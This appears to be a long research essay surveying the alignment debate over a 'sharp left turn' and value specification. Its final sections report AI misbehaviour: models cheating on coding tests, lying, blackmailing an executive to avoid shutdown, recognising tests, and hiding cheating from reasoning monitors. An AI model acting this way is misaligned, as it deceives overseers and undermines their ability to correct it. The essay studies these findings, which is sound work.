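A reader's review of the post, *Sharp Left Turn*, suggests how training itself could replace a system's goals. Early on, a neural network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that roughly do what its trainers want. Some of these rules are better at pursuing long-term aims, which earns higher scores, so training strengthens them until something like a single coherent planner largely controls the network's behaviour. Because training favours this planner for its scores, it need not inherit the goals that the loose collection roughly served, as long as it scores at least as well. The reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well, and the account doesn't show how often the planner's goals would differ in practice.

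In his second post, Soares argues that an AI may gain much of its new ability by thinking and accumulating knowledge rather than through training, just as modern people owe much of what they can do to culture and textbooks rather than genes. If most of its ability comes this way, developers who correct it only through training may be too late, and tools for reading its thoughts could fail at the same moment. Soares compares the users of these tools to someone who has scanned mammal brains throughout their evolution and must now make sense of one that has suddenly invented its own language and is thinking about topology. An AI wouldn't need to rewrite its own code for this to happen, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to do that.

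### Is evolution the right comparison?

Soares calls human evolution the one real example of intelligence being developed, and he relies on it for both halves of his argument, that ability leaps and that the original goal does not carry over.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that evolution produced a sudden leap for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn dies with them, and only their genes pass on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. By this estimate, once culture let humans hand down even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, their knowledge grew about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could improve them. In his account, the leap came from humans starting to pass on their learning,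 while brains improved smoothly the whole time.

AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into training one large model. They don't run a billion learning steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. Pope says that to repeat evolution's leap, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines in place of hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about their own cars from that.

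Pope makes a similar objection about goals. Each generation learns its values afresh from its own rewards and surroundings, so modern people are new learners with different experiences, not the same people evolution trained in ancient Africa and then released into modern cities. He thinks a human lifetime is the better comparison for training an AI. A commenter on Soares's second post gave the example that someone who grows up loving dogs would be unlikely to want a world without them, even after becoming enormously powerful. Psychologists could also study billions of lifetimes, whereas human evolution happened once.

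Christiano had made a related point in his June 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose which traits to select for. If humans had been bred for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thought they would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. The method might still break down, but perhaps only far beyond that range.

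In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also works on neuroscience, accepts much of this criticism but still expects a turn. He agrees that a lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, but he thinks Pope explains only how people generate and pass on ideas. Byrnes argues that open-ended progress also requires people to select the good ideas and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or a computer to check their proofs, because they can tell which ideas make sense. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that no public AI could do all of this to any significant degree, and that models were improving because people kept giving them better training. He uses “sharp left turn” to mean the change to AI that keeps learning by itself in any field, including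 those where nobody can check the answers.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of injury, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives, and people taking drugs because they dislike the appetite she gave them. Other writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, deny that humans have abandoned evolution's goal. Byrnes answers that nobody can say whether Ev, a fictional character, would be pleased, but that she would certainly be surprised, and AI developers might be too. He grants that developers have advantages she lacked, since they can test their systems, look inside them and supervise them as they run, whereas Ev was away the whole time.

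One commenter thought the enormous amount of computing required would keep progress gradual. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing needed for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving a model's errors would then take about a million times as much computing. Byrnes replied that he was talking about a different kind of improvement, like the way humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago.

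Pope's reply removes most of evolution's value as evidence that AI will suddenly leap in ability. It has less force against Byrnes, whose argument depends on what happens to goals when a learner keeps changing its own ideas and options. Human history offers some evidence about that, but AI that can't yet learn this way offers very little. Byrnes told the same commenter that observing today's models can't settle the argument, because none of them has reached the turn yet.

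### What would move Soares, Bensinger and Byrnes

Soares listed in advance some observations that would *not* change his mind. He didn't think it would mean much if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as any others, and he expected AI to keep improving on various measures of alignment until the turn came. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, he wrote, but an enhanced chimp would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive on learning what evolution had selected for. On his view, much of what the continuity camp would call success is weak evidence, because it is about equally likely whichever side is right. He admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected was already available, so sceptics were likely to remain sceptical until it was too late, which he called inconvenient.

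Soares named little that would count against his view beyond the capability levels that he hoped to recognise when he saw them. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, presumably by showing that the well doesn't exist or that goals have one too. He also proposed exchanging lists of training methods with people who thought like Ngo and Shah, and said he would update if one of theirs surprised him. He said he would regard it as an enormous advance if someone built an AI that predictably fills the universe with as much diamond as possible and keeps doing so after its abilities generalise. Diamond is easy to define, and the AI wouldn't have to obey anyone, so this would show only that people can aim a very capable system at something. None of these conditions has a date or a measurable threshold.

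A reader tried to get a more precise answer by asking whether Soares would change his mind if researchers found smooth scaling laws for in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. It was a good question, because in-context learning is a small, measurable version of the learning that Soares feared developers couldn't correct. Another reader replied by quoting the footnote in which Soares had discussed what might convince him. Soares doesn't seem to have answered.

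Researchers have since found regularities of this kind. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) describes how a model's performance improves as its prompt contains more examples. The laws also accurately predicted when such examples would bring back behaviour that later training had suppressed. Someone in the continuity camp can welcome this predictability, although the learning undid safety training. Performance on particular tasks is often less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines an earlier study and finds predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Sudden gains, and even losses as models got larger, were quite common. Neither result is much evidence for or against Soares's view, since he expects ordinary progress before the turn and never said whether it would be smooth or rough.

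Bensinger's conditions have to be inferred from an argument with Kulveit, who suspected that the discontinuity camp started with a deep assumption about intelligent systems and found arguments to fit it. Bensinger denied this, saying he was no more committed to discontinuity than to the view that not everything is a sphere. He based his expectations on two ordinary beliefs. The first is that AGI is an invention, and inventions start working at a particular time. He thought Christiano believed this as much as he did, and that they might differ only over whether somebody had already invented AGI. The second is that general intelligence is powerful because problems overlap. He said it would be easier to build an excellent physicist that can also learn chemistry than one that can't, however many chemistry textbooks it reads.

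Bensinger attached no test to this, but an AI that excelled in one science and remained very bad at neighbouring ones would count against the second belief. By late 2026, AI had settled famous questions in mathematics but had done badly at designing tests for METR. Mathematics and test design are further apart than physics and chemistry, so this mismatch is weak evidence against him. He could also say that AGI hasn't arrived yet, and that he would expect uneven ability until it does.

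Byrnes accepted the assumption that AI tools would make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. But he didn't expect tenfold gains, or AI that fully replaces the researchers, until after AI could do open-ended learning by itself. A tenfold gain from systems that clearly lacked this ability would therefore count against his view. METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which is above his rough 50% and far below tenfold, but it concerns progress in AI ability rather than alignment research.

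The recent proofs of famous conjectures don't count against Byrnes either, because he expected AI to advance quickly in mathematics, where software can judge proofs perfectly. He thought the turn would probably take longer than a single training run, and imagined a transition of perhaps a couple of years, which he cynically expected people to squander. His expected timing is hard to distinguish from Christiano and Cotra's.

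### An alignment paper written by AI

Karnofsky gives the most explicit conditions. His *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed, summarises a long exchange about whether AI can do valuable alignment research without becoming dangerous in the process.

The two men imagined a model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Its developers would train it with around ten rounds of reinforcement learning to act exactly as a particular alignment researcher, Alice, would. Karnofsky chose this method because he thought it was unusually safe. Alice avoids doing anything obviously terrible, so a perfect imitation of her would too.

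Soares thought the model would be dangerous anyway, because predicting what Alice does at the frontier of research requires learning what makes her effective. She asks what she is really trying to do, gathers knowledge that might be useful later, and removes obstacles. Alignment researchers call such aims convergent instrumental subgoals, because they help with nearly any final goal. Human behaviour is full of examples, so a model learns them easily.

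Alice's decency is harder to learn. In the training data, she doesn't murder people for their money, but a selfish Alice wouldn't either, because it is rarely a good plan. A model could predict her well without acquiring her values. When the research later leads to unfamiliar situations, the model's mistakes in pursuing useful subgoals tend to get corrected because it can detect that it is making no progress, but nothing similar corrects its mistakes about decency.

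Karnofsky found this plausible but much less certain. He suspected that a system could do excellent alignment research while being rather stupid in other ways and without reflecting on its own aims. He put Soares's confidence at about 85%, and said that someone who had thought about the matter in far more detail than he had might reasonably reach 70%. The difference mattered for what to do, because if the imagined method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that humanity might simply get lucky. At 10% or less, he would think it needed a big advance, for example in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

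Karnofsky then proposed that Soares should shift his view if an AI were, in effect, the top contributor to a good alignment paper. He counted a paper as good if it reached the 20th percentile of a list of about a dozen papers and posts, including work by Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. The AI's training would have to resemble the methods of 2023, and some such AI would have to seem silly in important ways. The paper would also have to grapple with the problem rather than rely on a clever trick, and everyone would have to be alive to read it.

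Karnofsky said the opposite result would make him update his own view. In that case, AI would be making great strides and would fairly often be the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but would be producing noticeably little alignment research of that quality.

Soares liked the attempt to be explicit but was less hopeful about getting a clear signal, because people had often put their hopes in alignment work that he considered obviously useless. Karnofsky saw the same problem. If he found a paper impressive and Soares didn't, both would feel vindicated. They set no date and didn't say how far either would move. To bring Soares from 85% to 50%, the paper would have to be 5.7 times as probable on Karnofsky's view as on his own:

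85% ÷ 15% ≈ 5.7, or about 2.5 bits

Even that would have left his overall pessimism mostly intact, because he said it rested on several separate ways things could go wrong, of which this was only one.

Half of the condition Karnofsky set for himself has now been met, at least in mathematics, where AI has produced results far more interesting than an average journal article. The other half is harder to judge. METR's experience with tests that models designed slightly supports Soares's view, but designing tests is a small part of alignment research.

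The observation that Soares said would change his mind has since become harder to use as a test. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, and both men had agreed that ambitious training on outcomes pushes a system hard towards convergent subgoals. Soares thinks good research depends on those subgoals, so an excellent paper from a system trained this way would surprise him less than one from the imitator they discussed.

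### What would move the continuity camp

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides Soares's argument into separate claims: AI's abilities generalise to many fields, they do so all at once and discontinuously, the alignment methods that worked before this stop working, and people fail to intervene.

In a later retrospective, Krakovna still endorsed this breakdown, but noted that a more widely shared account of AI risk depends on much weaker claims. Abilities have to generalise far and people have to fail to intervene, but no discontinuity is required. Alignment methods don't have to collapse either, as long as they miss something important, such as deceptive reasoning that an interpretability tool fails to detect. Krakovna doesn't name any observation in the retrospective that would change her mind.

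Pope's proposal comes closest to an experiment. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI, and said he expected none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. A single case among the 88 pairs in which an advance ruined a technique would count against him. He urged researchers to choose pairs at random and measure what happened. He made an exception for interpretability methods that depend on the details of a network's structure, and he was more worried about AI that repeatedly refines its own training data.

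A clear failure on this test would favour Soares, but 88 successes would be only weak evidence for Pope. Most of the advances on Pope's list were ordinary gains in efficiency, such as storing numbers with less precision or reusing good text, and Soares would also expect alignment to survive those.

Christiano would have been moved by an argument that gave a concrete account of how an AI could think and a reason why known alignment methods couldn't handle it. Commenting on Soares's second post, he said he was keen to hear one. He said his group regularly tried to think of ways an AI might gain abilities far outside its training, such as trial and error after release or long chains of deduction, and then asked whether a proposed alignment method would keep up. They had found real problems but nothing that seemed fatal, and he thought Soares's description was too vague to add to the list. The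 researcher John Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely might itself be the hard part. If so, someone who waits for a concrete example would overlook the problem for as long as it remained hard to describe. Wentworth's warning is fair, but it gives no reason to believe in this particular problem.

Shah, replying to the same post, took Soares to believe that there is roughly one natural structure for capable minds, which nearly any AGI will end up with. Shah agreed that if this was right, the methods he had in mind wouldn't help much, unless they succeeded so well that people came to understand intelligence itself. But he thought a single structure was unlikely, and if capable minds could have several, closer supervision during training might determine which one emerged. Strong evidence for a single structure would therefore shift his view, though he didn't say what that evidence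 would look like. Ngo, replying separately, gave Soares's view a probability of around 20%.

Christiano has estimated how strongly people would respond to danger, in a discussion with a more pessimistic researcher. If the danger looked significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI by three to six months. In his typical bad scenario, the delay was one to two years. He also predicted that alignment would receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risk appeared, while the other researcher expected only 1% to 5%. Spending below 5% while the danger was plain would therefore count against Christiano. It would bear on Krakovna's last claim, about people failing to intervene, but would not show whether the methods work.

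### A gap that smooth progress doesn't close

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, bases its argument on a difficulty that exists even without a leap in ability. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI that is too weak to overpower them, but the methods have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. Even a tiny rise in ability changes an AI's situation if it makes the AI strong enough, because an AI with no chance of winning has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

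Collier's complaint that the story needs a radical break before the first AGI therefore addresses only part of the argument. Small steps would give people many nearly dangerous systems to learn from, but none of those systems would have had a real opportunity to take over. MacAskill can accept this, since he never treated steady progress as a guarantee of safety. The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn from the last safe system about the first unsafe one.

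Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, discussed this with the podcaster Robert Wiblin on 4 December 2025. He accepted some risk that alignment will fail to generalise when AI becomes able to take over. But he thought people could already make progress by trial and error on the underlying problems, such as how to supervise systems cleverer than themselves. He had given a similar reason in an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, where the first disagreement he listed was that a gradual takeoff lets people correct AI as they go.

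Wiblin asked Shah whether the next few years might bring a model that was unexpectedly capable or unexpectedly evil. Shah thought an unexpectedly capable model was unlikely, because even in an intelligence explosion he expected ability to rise smoothly relative to the computing and labour that went into it. But he thought a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes in the later stages of training can have big effects. Anyone whose safety argument relies on a model's good behaviour therefore has to test each new version.

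Shah, a leading member of the continuity camp, concedes part of Soares's argument here. If behaviour can jump while ability rises smoothly, good behaviour in one model is weaker evidence about its successor than the steady rise in ability suggests. But Shah doesn't think these jumps must be for the worse, and tests can catch them unless a model can hide its intentions.

In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Shah said he was optimistic mainly because he had found no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He also gave reasons that evidence could undermine. Developers were training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, so he expected the models to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than form long-range ambitions. Training on year-long tasks would weaken that reason. He also thought that most reported cases of models lying or scheming didn't look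 like a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own, so a clear case of an AI doing that should count against his view.

His forecast for takeoff is easier to check. He expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient. He thought it would then take years to reach a full intelligence explosion, so he would be wrong if it took only months.

### The alignment conditions compared

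None of the conditions in this table has a fixed date. Those marked "implied" follow from a person's arguments, but the person didn't offer them as tests.

| Person | Camp | What would count against their view | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Discontinuity | A technical understanding of intelligence that undermines the turn; great ability without a turn; a training method that surprises him | None |
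| Soares, as Karnofsky proposed | Discontinuity | AI trained by roughly 2023 methods leads good alignment research and no disaster follows | A paper at the 20th percentile of a named list |
| Bensinger | Discontinuity | AI excels in one science but can't learn a neighbouring one (implied) | None |
| Byrnes | Discontinuity, perhaps spread over a couple of years | AI that can't learn openly by itself transforms alignment research (implied) | A tenfold gain in productivity |
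| Karnofsky | Continuity, though he expects a very fast takeoff | AI often leads work worthy of *Science* or *Nature* but does little serious alignment research | A "noticeable" lack |
| Pope | Continuity | An advance in ability ruins an alignment technique | One of 88 pairs |
| Christiano | Continuity | A concrete account of AI thinking that known methods can't handle | None |
| Christiano, on society's response | Continuity | Alignment receives little investment although the danger is plain (implied) | Less than 5% of the total |
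| Shah | Continuity | Strong evidence that capable minds share one natural structure (implied) | None |
| Shah, on takeoff | Continuity | Automated AI researchers lead quickly to a full intelligence explosion (implied) | Months instead of years |
| Krakovna | Neither | No condition in her retrospective | None |

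## Did language models' grasp of human values count against the discontinuity camp?

Soares wrote in 2022, two years after GPT-3 was released, that good answers to moral questions wouldn't change his mind. A later dispute concerned what he and his colleagues had believed before such models existed. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had long treated specifying human values as a hard part of alignment. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4 had made it look easier, so they should become more optimistic. They answered that he had misread them. Nobody had written down in advance what evidence should change their minds, so both sides argued from old essays and talks.

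Barnett's claim is narrower than people often assume. It concerns value identification, also called value specification, which means producing an explicit function that judges how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Programmers can consult such a function and build it into another system, whereas an AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected very advanced AI to understand human values, and that it saw making AI care about them as a further difficulty.

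GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally typed. Barnett concluded that it was on the way to providing the function, and that later models that handled both images and text would soon be good enough to use. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was easy.

### The older texts

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) argues that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In it, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. A fire has trapped the user's mother in a building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions,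 she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Adding more conditions doesn't help, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and perhaps the dog that runs for a fireman.

He didn't think labelled examples would easily solve the problem. *Magical Categories* (2008) considers a system that learns to recognise smiles from labelled photographs. An enormous number of concepts fit those labels but would classify new photographs differently. Just 20 new photographs can be labelled in 2^20, or about a million, ways, all consistent with the training data. The system may therefore learn a concept that its programmers didn't intend.

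In the abstract of an early version of his paper *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Barnett quotes the 2016 version, in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares gave the example of the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cares about. Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in correctly connecting the AI's choice of actions to the resulting goal, but he didn't say which would be harder.

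Barnett's best support is a passage he quoted in 2024 from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered alignment. According to the passage, building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right goal were very simple to encode, but this isn't the case "because niceness requires a lot of work to specify". On this account, the difficulty of alignment depends partly on the difficulty of specification, as Barnett said it did.

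### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because getting something complex into an AI's *preferences* is harder and more dangerous than getting something simple there. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might belong in the machine if anyone could build it, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can.

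In the same discussion, Bensinger restated Soares's argument that training corrects faulty reasoning but not faulty goals. He wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI believes something false, but not when it has the wrong preferences.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers can design training to correct bad preferences as well. They can reward decent behaviour in half the examples, and their feedback can become more detailed as the system improves. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its programmers will help it do so. It behaves the same as an AI with the intended goal, so training wouldn't favour one over the other. That seems right, but it shows only that training could produce such an AI without anyone noticing, not how likely this is. 1a3orn had argued that people who expect training to go wrong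 should identify the part of the training process that would cause it.

Soares estimated that choosing something worth pursuing was less than 20% of the problem, and that aiming the AI at anything at all was most of the rest. He also recalled correctly predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for a language model than other questions. He said this to researchers from OpenAI or perhaps Anthropic, who had suggested testing whether models had trouble with ethical questions. The prediction counts in his favour only to a limited extent because, as another commenter, Martin Randall, noted, GPT-3 had already come out by then, and Barnett was asking about beliefs from before it.

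### What the texts support

Nobody in this exchange disputes that MIRI expected superintelligence to understand people. MIRI warned in its 2017 research agenda that building a system intelligent enough to work out the intended goals wasn't sufficient, and Soares made the same point in the abstract of his 2016 paper. In a 2016 talk that Barnett cites, Yudkowsky described an AI whose programmers had told it to produce smiles. The AI understands the programmers well enough to know that they would object to its plan to alter people's brains, so it hides the plan.

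Barnett is right that MIRI also treated specification as a hard problem. In the story about smiles, the programmers fail because they gave the AI the wrong goal, and the broom and the Outcome Pump go wrong for the same reason. The 2017 agenda called writing out an operator's full intentions "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, and proposed that AI learn them from data instead. Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and preferring is real, but it doesn't answer Barnett's point, because a usable measure of what is good is more than a prediction inside the AI.

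The texts don't show how much of the alignment problem MIRI thought specification was. Bensinger said that in 2014 MIRI reluctantly adopted "value specification" as a name for the part of alignment that would remain once people could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. He said MIRI considered this part "smallish but nontrivial". He and Soares gave their estimates of its size from memory, after GPT-4 came out. Barnett, on the other side, cited an Arbital article according to which a function for human values would probably solve "the whole problem". But that function had to take a complete physical description of the universe and return what people truly value, which is far more than GPT-4 can do.

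MIRI's best defence is Yudkowsky's *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), which Barnett's essay doesn't discuss. Yudkowsky describes an AI that learns values from examples of happy, smiling people. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to be "experimentally validated". Once the AI is intelligent enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. So he said eight years before GPT-4 that early success was compatible with later disaster. On that account, a weak system's good behaviour barely favours either side (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

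However, the order of events counts against MIRI. In a 2013 essay, written before he joined the institute, Bensinger argued that programmers can't ask a superintelligence how to write the goals of the simpler AI that will grow into it, because they need the answer before they can build that simpler AI. He also wrote that it would be hard to train an AI by rewarding it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers now do something similar when they reward models for answers that human raters prefer, though what raters prefer isn't always correct. Bensinger has since said that parts of the essay were wrong or confusing. He also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general.

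This lets developers refer to ideas a model has already learned, such as honesty or harm, while the model is still too weak to be very dangerous. That fits the continuity camp's view better, because the camp expects useful partial abilities to arrive early. I think this is modest evidence against MIRI's old picture of how AI would develop, and much weaker evidence that alignment will succeed.

Yudkowsky said he had updated in one small way towards optimism, because language models were now at the centre of AI and developers might be able to make readable English an essential part of a system's thinking. But he considered the success of deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can readily see how such networks work. He therefore became more pessimistic overall, during a period when Barnett thought he should have become less so.

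### Predicting, representing and caring

Value learning can mean predicting human judgements, representing them in a form that a system can use as a goal, or being motivated by them. Language models could largely predict human judgements by 2023, and current models clearly can, at least for ordinary situations described in words. Both sides say MIRI never doubted that AI could do this.

Barnett has a good case on representation. In the discussion of his essay, he accepted a summary in which a short piece of code queries a language model about what is good. The AI would then need to care about the output of a simple program rather than the whole of human morality. Bensinger replied that code that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers is also short, and wouldn't solve alignment. Others pointed out that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while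 a language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning.

Barnett's plan was roughly to have a language model judge whether outcomes are good and to use its judgements as rewards in training a more capable AI. He gave the general strategy more than a 50% chance of working to his satisfaction, with some further engineering and a way to make the trained system adopt the goal it was rewarded for pursuing. Kokotajlo objected that finding such a way sounded like basically the whole alignment problem. He imagined a system that aims for whatever the judge would score highly. If it read about a harmful text that fools the judge into a high score, it would produce that text at once.

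Soares expected trouble even if an AI faithfully adopted GPT-4's idea of morality. That idea works for everyday cases, but he thought a very powerful system pursuing it would find terrible outcomes that still fit it. In his view, a better ethicist wouldn't fix this, because people's approval of particular cases doesn't contain enough information to determine what they value. So current models' representation of human values is useful for training chatbots, but nobody has shown that it would remain reliable if a much stronger system tried to maximise it.

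Another commenter explained why a better grasp of values may not make an AI more likely to adopt them. Suppose that training favours simpler goals, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. If human values take 1,000 bits and an unwanted goal takes 990, the unwanted goal is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. An AI that understands the world better might need only 40 bits to describe human values and 30 to describe the unwanted goal. Both are now easier to describe, but the unwanted goal is still 1,024 times as likely. Barnett's argument holds only if language models make good goals easier to describe *relative to bad ones*, and GPT-4's answers to ethical questions don't show whether they do.

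Whether models are motivated by human values is harder to establish. One participant asked for evidence that GPT-4 merely predicts preferences and doesn't have any, and nobody gave a decisive answer. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shared MIRI's view of the dispute, thought that current models do care about people's preferences. But he doubted that a powerful AI would care robustly, without also wanting other things or abandoning those preferences under pressure. He would update his view if developers could make models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters to catch bad requests and answers. Good behaviour in ordinary use can't settle this, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments that tempt models to misbehave.

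### What would have settled it

In 2010, Yudkowsky and his colleagues could have set a useful condition for changing their minds, such as a program being able to judge descriptions of everyday outcomes before any AI could overpower humanity. They could have counted it as a success if the program agreed with an average adult as often as two adults agree with each other. They would also have had to say how much a success would raise their hopes.

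That last number matters a lot. Suppose someone in 2010 gave a 50% chance that people would learn to specify human values in time and, if they did, a 10% chance that they could make a powerful AI pursue those values.

Before: 50% × 10% = 5% chance of success

After learning that specification is solved: 100% × 10% = 10%

If someone's estimated chance of success rises from 5% to 10%, it doubles, but the chance of failure falls only from 95% to 90%. With these made-up numbers, Barnett would be right that the person should update, and Yudkowsky would be right that the outlook was still terrible. Randall likewise thought Barnett had identified a real change, but judged that the essay dealt with about half of one item on Yudkowsky's list of 43 lethal problems, leaving enough to kill everyone "~42.5 times".

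Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people could do but language models wouldn't be able to do by about 2028. Soares eventually suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to invent proposals such as Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly, giving people what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But Soares said this was only loosely related to the ability that mattered, and that an AI that passed still might not be a safe source of values. The test is a poor one for Barnett's claim because passing it would show original thought about alignment.

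One reader of the essay derived a better test from Yudkowsky's belief that human values come from evolution. If they do, they can't be more complex than the human genome, so GPT-4, which the reader put at about 1,000 times the genome's size, should have ample room for them. It would be surprising, though, if a model much smaller than the genome could represent them accurately. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, the size of a model with 375 million parameters stored at 16 bits each. If a model well below that size matched people's moral judgements, that would be evidence that human values are simpler than Yudkowsky thought, though it wouldn't show that an AI had adopted them.

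Barnett and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2024 without settling it. In May, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting it, and that it concerned the complexity of what an AI must value, not what a superintelligence could understand. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise. Yudkowsky then granted that a perfect way of evaluating outcomes "could possibly simplify some particular approaches" to alignment, but he thought they would still be too hard. He argued that any such evaluator has to exist physically, so an AI could seize or corrupt it, for instance by drugging the person who presses the reward button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, because checking work tends to be easier than producing it.

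Comments on Barnett's essay continued into January 2025, but neither side seems to have changed its position since.

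## What have tests of successive AI models shown about alignment?

Current models can describe human values well, but that doesn't show whether they act on those values or will keep doing so as they become more capable. Developers now repeat some behavioural tests on each new release. Soares said in 2022 that he expected measures of alignment to keep improving until the sharp left turn, so better scores are weak evidence against his view. The continuity camp expects developers to find faults in each generation and fix them before the next, so a fault that kept growing despite developers' efforts would have been evidence against that view.

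### Misbehaviour from one release to the next

For part of 2025, alignment seemed to be getting worse. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied often. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. Soares and Karnofsky had both expected ambitious training on outcomes to cause trouble.

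Later models showed lower rates of several kinds of misbehavior. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on tasks where shortcuts were easy to take. In August, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of o3's answers in a realistic sample of conversations were deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's. When testers removed the images from questions about them, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 9% of the time.

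The largest drop was in blackmail. In a test that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of trials. Anthropic then created training data to reduce this kind of misconduct, and Leike reports that the rate has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out four months after Opus 4.

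Anthropic's broadest measure is an automated audit. One AI model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. Another model then grades the transcript. Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Opus 4 on this audit, and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Anthropic found that some training data was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested, and removed that data. The resulting model noticed tests less often and misbehaved less. If its good scores had depended mainly on spotting tests, misconduct should have gone up. This is reassuring, but it concerns one model, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

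Cotra, who is in the continuity camp, is more doubtful about such scores. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the alignment benchmarks. The blackmail result is open to this objection because Anthropic trained against the behaviour it was measuring.

The improvement is compatible with both camps' views, but the continuity camp probably thought it more likely, since it expected trial and error to work. Someone with Soares's view might have expected more faults to resist correction. If, as a made-up example, the continuity camp had given it a 90% probability and the other camp 75%, the improvement would favour the continuity camp by 1.2 to 1, or about a quarter of a bit of evidence.

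### Fewer admissions, more cheating

Google found a case in which one measure of cheating improved while the cheating got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

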